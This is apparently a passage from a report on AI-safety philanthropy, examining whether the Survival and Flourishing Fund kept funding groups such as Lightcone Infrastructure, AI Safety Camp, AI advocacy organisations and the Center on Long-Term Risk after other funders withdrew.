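On these figures, SFF supplied about 13% of the donated money, a little above the 10% minimum for a material share. Its share of Lightcone's total spending would be only about 6%, but that total includes $3.2 million that Lighthaven earned from its customers. The 13% figure is the better guide because Lighthaven nearly pays for itself and Lightcone's difficulty was in replacing donations. Donors to the 2024 appeal covered roughly two-thirds of the gap.

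Lightcone would probably have survived 2025 without SFF's grant. Money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund arrived mid-year and let it make the deferred interest payment, but its backup plan was an expensive loan against a neighboring property worth about $1 million.

The next winter, Lightcone said it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, and that it needed $2 million to carry on as before. SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million in donations, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, but the advance cut that in half. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows $1,457,155 raised through one donation platform. The match on that sum would be about $182,000, so individual donors had passed the shutdown threshold without the match.

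SFF might have given Lightcone more under different recusal rules. Lightcone's staff are friends with many of the people SFF recruits, and about half of the recommenders have historically had to recuse themselves from judging it. Some of Open Philanthropy's money probably still reached Lightcone indirectly. The training program MATS, which Open Philanthropy funded heavily, brought Lightcone's venue, Lighthaven, about $1.2 million in revenue in 2025, more than a third of the venue's income. MATS has since arranged to move its summer program to a space of its own.

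The work clearly continued. LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in 2024 by Google's count, though Lightcone thinks AI agents browsing the site have inflated the increase. Lighthaven had its busiest year. Lightcone also built the website for AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that drew more than 9 million views.

### Was Lightcone worth the money?

Some people who know Lightcone well think donors should give elsewhere. Mikhail Samin advised against giving to it, partly because he distrusts how Oliver Habryka runs it and partly because LessWrong costs much less to run than Lightcone spends. Another critic would happily fund Lighthaven but doubts that LessWrong does more good than the independent blogs it may be drawing writers from. A third suggested halving the salaries, which averaged about $230,000 for six people. Habryka's policy is to pay staff about 70% of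 what they could earn in industry, and he says pay has fallen below that.

Open Philanthropy's own surveys provide some evidence on the other side. In 2023 it asked roughly 350 people, many of them doing work it considered promising, what had most influenced their careers. They mentioned LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects about 55 times, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours 125 times. Habryka divided these counts by each group's budget and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called this an abuse of numbers, and he was right, because the survey left out people whom these projects had put off.

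Rose thought LessWrong had been strongly positive, but he guessed that extra money does less at Lightcone than at many other grantees, because users write most of the site's content. This is compatible with the critics' view that LessWrong is valuable but its next new feature isn't.

A donor who gave $10,000 raised the possibility that LessWrong could have done harm by becoming so closely associated with AI risk. The future may depend on whether powerful people take the risk seriously, and they may listen to famous professors but dismiss the same ideas from "nerdy weirdos". The donor still gave, but Moskovitz, who had similar worries about reputation, drew the opposite conclusion.

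### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program in which people propose projects and recruit teams to work on them for about three months. By late 2023, 251 people had taken part over eight editions, and the camp had run out of money.

Open Philanthropy did not drop AI Safety Camp, but in early 2023 it declined the organizers' request to replace money they had received from FTX. The organizers said they had never applied to its regular programs, which they thought didn't suit them. They had frozen $255,000 in case FTX's creditors tried to reclaim it, which left them without a year's salary for three staff. One of the three left, and the other two, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp had $99,000 left from an earlier SFF grant, but only for participants' stipends.

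The Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for earlier camps, was the funder that actually withdrew. Habryka evaluated the 2023 program for it and recommended against a grant. He said he was unexcited about almost all the projects and thought the people leading them were markedly worse than in past years. He considered funding only the good teams but decided there were too few.

The fund was also short of money. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that it had raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, and that 28% of its grants from earlier that year would have failed the new standard. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so it had at least some indirect influence on what the fund could afford. But Habryka objected to the projects, and more money might not have changed his mind.

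SFF seems to have lost interest in the camp at the same time. Its lists for the second half of 2023 and for 2024 have no entry for it. The organizers said the same person had evaluated them for both funds, which were nominally separate. They guessed that he was not very interested in most of the projects.

In January 2024 the organizers published *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. One former participant had given €5,000, and five donors had offered $7,000 on Manifund, on condition that the appeal reached $28,000. The camp raised enough to run a cheap tenth edition in 2025. In their next appeal, the organizers asked for at least $15,000 to stay available, $70,000 to host 35 projects, or $300,000 to pay stipends as well.

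SFF supported AI Safety Camp again in 2025, recommending $200,000, including a $110,000 Matching Pledge. All of it came from the Freedom Track, while the Main Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender gave nothing. The camp's fundraising page quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the Freedom Track's three recommenders, as writing in late 2024 that if he were going to back a program for bringing in new talent, he would start with this one. The camp may have improved, but a change of evaluators is at least as likely to explain the renewed support.

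This was a lot of money for such a small program. The $90,000 that required no matching was more than the camp had requested to host 35 projects. By early 2026, AI Safety Camp had $50,000 of the match left to claim, which implies donors had already unlocked about $60,000. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* lists an eleventh edition with 27 projects, running from January to April 2026.

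Volunteers and small donors saved the camp in 2024, and SFF made its funding more secure a year or more later. Projects that began at the camp won about $1.4 million in grants, roughly half of it from SFF, which had been funding such projects throughout. Open Philanthropy gave $200,000 to one of them, the AI policy project that became the AI Standards Lab.

### Had the camp's funders been right to leave?

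Thomas Kwa, commenting on the 2024 appeal, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had declined for some good reason. He expected the camp to attract weaker people because MATS had become more prestigious. Only two of the papers on the camp's list were from 2022 or later. He was also worried about Ellen's judgment, because Ellen kept sharing work by Forrest Landry, who argues that highly capable AI can never stay safe. Kwa was 90% sure this work was crankery.

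Linsefors replied that the camp exists for the people MATS misses. MATS takes few applicants and pairs them with well-known researchers, while the camp uses little-known project leaders and admits many more participants, some of whom later get into MATS. She and Ellen also choose projects separately, and Linsefors chose most of them. She didn't share Ellen's view that making AI safe is impossible.

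The participant who gave €5,000 now works at Apollo Research and says he might never have entered the field without the camp. He remembers Ellen posting strange technical arguments during his edition too, but thought the program was excellent. At least six alumni were working at Apollo, including both its founders. Another former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, thought the camp had less impact than MATS but guessed it was about 50 times cheaper.

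The camp commissioned a study from Arb Research, which preliminarily estimated that the camp produces one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. That would be a bargain if the estimate holds up, but it depends on how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. The most successful alumni also mostly attended before the decline that Habryka described, so their careers are good evidence for the earlier camp but little evidence about whether he was right about the 2023 one.

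### Advocacy for strict limits on AI

SFF greatly increased its support for several advocacy groups in 2025. The table's pre-2025 amounts cover only the second half of 2023 and 2024, and they include recommendations from Lightspeed Grants.

| Group | SFF before 2025 | SFF in 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 | Unresolved |
| Palisade Research | $1,152,000 | $1,133,000 | $1.68 million in 2024 |
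| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | Grants ended before its policy work began |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 | Unresolved |

SFF's recommendation for the AI Policy Institute grew more than elevenfold in a year, with no matching condition. No known Open Philanthropy grant to the institute ended before this, so nothing suggests that SFF was replacing lost funding. SFF was expanding a group that it had only recently begun to support on this scale. The institute then had no entry of its own in 2026, which shows that a large SFF grant may not be repeated.

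SFF and Open Philanthropy both supported Palisade. SFF and Lightspeed recommended $566,000 for it in the second half of 2023, before Open Philanthropy's known grant in 2024. SFF may have helped Palisade attract a larger funder, but that is different from replacing one that had left. Most of SFF's 2025 recommendation for Palisade, $928,000, depended on other people's donations.

Open Philanthropy once gave MIRI large grants for mathematical research, but that funding ended before MIRI turned to policy. SFF's 2025 money therefore helped expand a new campaign rather than continue work that Open Philanthropy had funded.

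The movement to halt AI development is the best example of work that Tallinn's money helped to start. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed three Lightspeed recommendations for it: $20,000 for PauseAI, $88,900 for a moratorium movement and $30,000 for another moratorium project. These sums were small, and PauseAI was absent from SFF's lists for the next two years. SFF's 2026 list included a recommendation of $1.5 million for PauseAI.

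One potential donor who liked AI Safety Camp told its organizers on Manifund that the camp's support for stopping or pausing AI made him hesitate to donate. Ellen answered that the camp hosted only about five such projects a year, though he personally hoped for more, and about five times as many others.

Others think advocacy deserves much more of the money. One evaluator quoted by Lightcone Infrastructure illustrated this with made-up numbers. If there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better, a donation to Lightcone is worth two points. If well-chosen policy work is worth five, the donor should fund the policy group instead. The argument depends on the value assigned to policy work, which nobody has a good way to measure. That value could be negative if a campaign makes politicians hostile to the whole subject.

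### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. One concern is that powerful AI systems might cause such suffering by threatening or fighting each other. Most AI safety work aims to prevent human extinction, and it could succeed without removing these risks.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the center in 2025, with no matching condition. The center doesn't appear on the lists for the second half of 2023 or for 2024. Surprisingly for such an unusual agenda, $117,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and $83,000 from the Freedom Track. The center seems to have had mild support from several people, while MIRI and PIBBSS had a few enthusiastic supporters.

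That is not enough to say that SFF sustained the research. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy had funded the center and, if so, when it stopped. The center's budget and main donors in 2025 are also missing from the record. At the salaries SFF was paying independent theorists, $200,000 would support roughly one researcher for a year. The money could have been a useful addition to the center's income, or it could have kept a project open.

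### Exit grants, closures and gaps

Open Philanthropy withdrew from at least two other grantees on known dates. It gave the Center for AI Safety a $1.87 million exit grant in October 2023, meant to cover about one more year. SFF recommended $893,000 for the center later that year and $1.15 million in 2024, and the 2024 amount would replace about 61% of a year's lost support. The Foundation for American Innovation got its exit grant in July 2024, and SFF recommended $777,000 for it in 2025. Both groups kept getting substantial sums after Open Philanthropy left, but it is impossible to tell how much they depended on SFF without seeing their full budgets.

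SFF then sharply cut its funding for the Center for AI Safety in 2025, so if it filled the gap, it did so for about two years.

SFF's support doesn't always keep an organization from shrinking or closing. Lightcone lost more than half of its budget while SFF was funding it. The Long-Term Future Fund, for which SFF recommended $564,000 in the second half of 2023, is closing, according to a notice posted alongside AI Safety Camp's appeal. Its managers had decided to step back, and they thought donors had given because they trusted those particular managers. More money from SFF would not have solved that. EA Funds has launched a new fund, but AI Safety Camp can no longer win back its old funder.

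Other grantees stop appearing. Orthogonal, which received money from both SFF and Lightspeed in 2023, is not on the 2024 or 2025 list. SFF recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy in 2024 and listed nothing for it in 2025. Either group may have closed, found other donors or failed to persuade the new recommenders. A gap can be misleading, though. AI Impacts received recommendations totaling $341,000 in late 2023, was not listed for two rounds and came back in 2026.

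SFF came closest to dropping an agenda with Landry's argument that safe AGI is impossible. It recommended $170,000 for this work and then another $135,000 in 2024 under the name AGI Inherent Non-Safety. The project is not on the 2025 list. But SFF resumed funding AI Safety Camp that year, and Ellen supports projects there based on similar conclusions, so some of the money may still reach people who share Landry's view.

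### Which cases meet the test

| Case | Another funder left | SFF paid afterwards | Material share | Work continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Open Philanthropy, 2023–2024 | Yes | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| AI Safety Camp | Long-Term Future Fund, about 2023 | Yes, after a gap | Yes | Yes |
| Advocacy groups | No known withdrawal from this work | Yes | Varies | Yes |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

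Of the four, only Lightcone meets all the conditions for work that Open Philanthropy dropped. But SFF was one of Lightcone's many supporters, and its most important contribution may have been the money for the FTX settlement. AI Safety Camp was dropped by a different funder, and it meets the conditions only from 2025.
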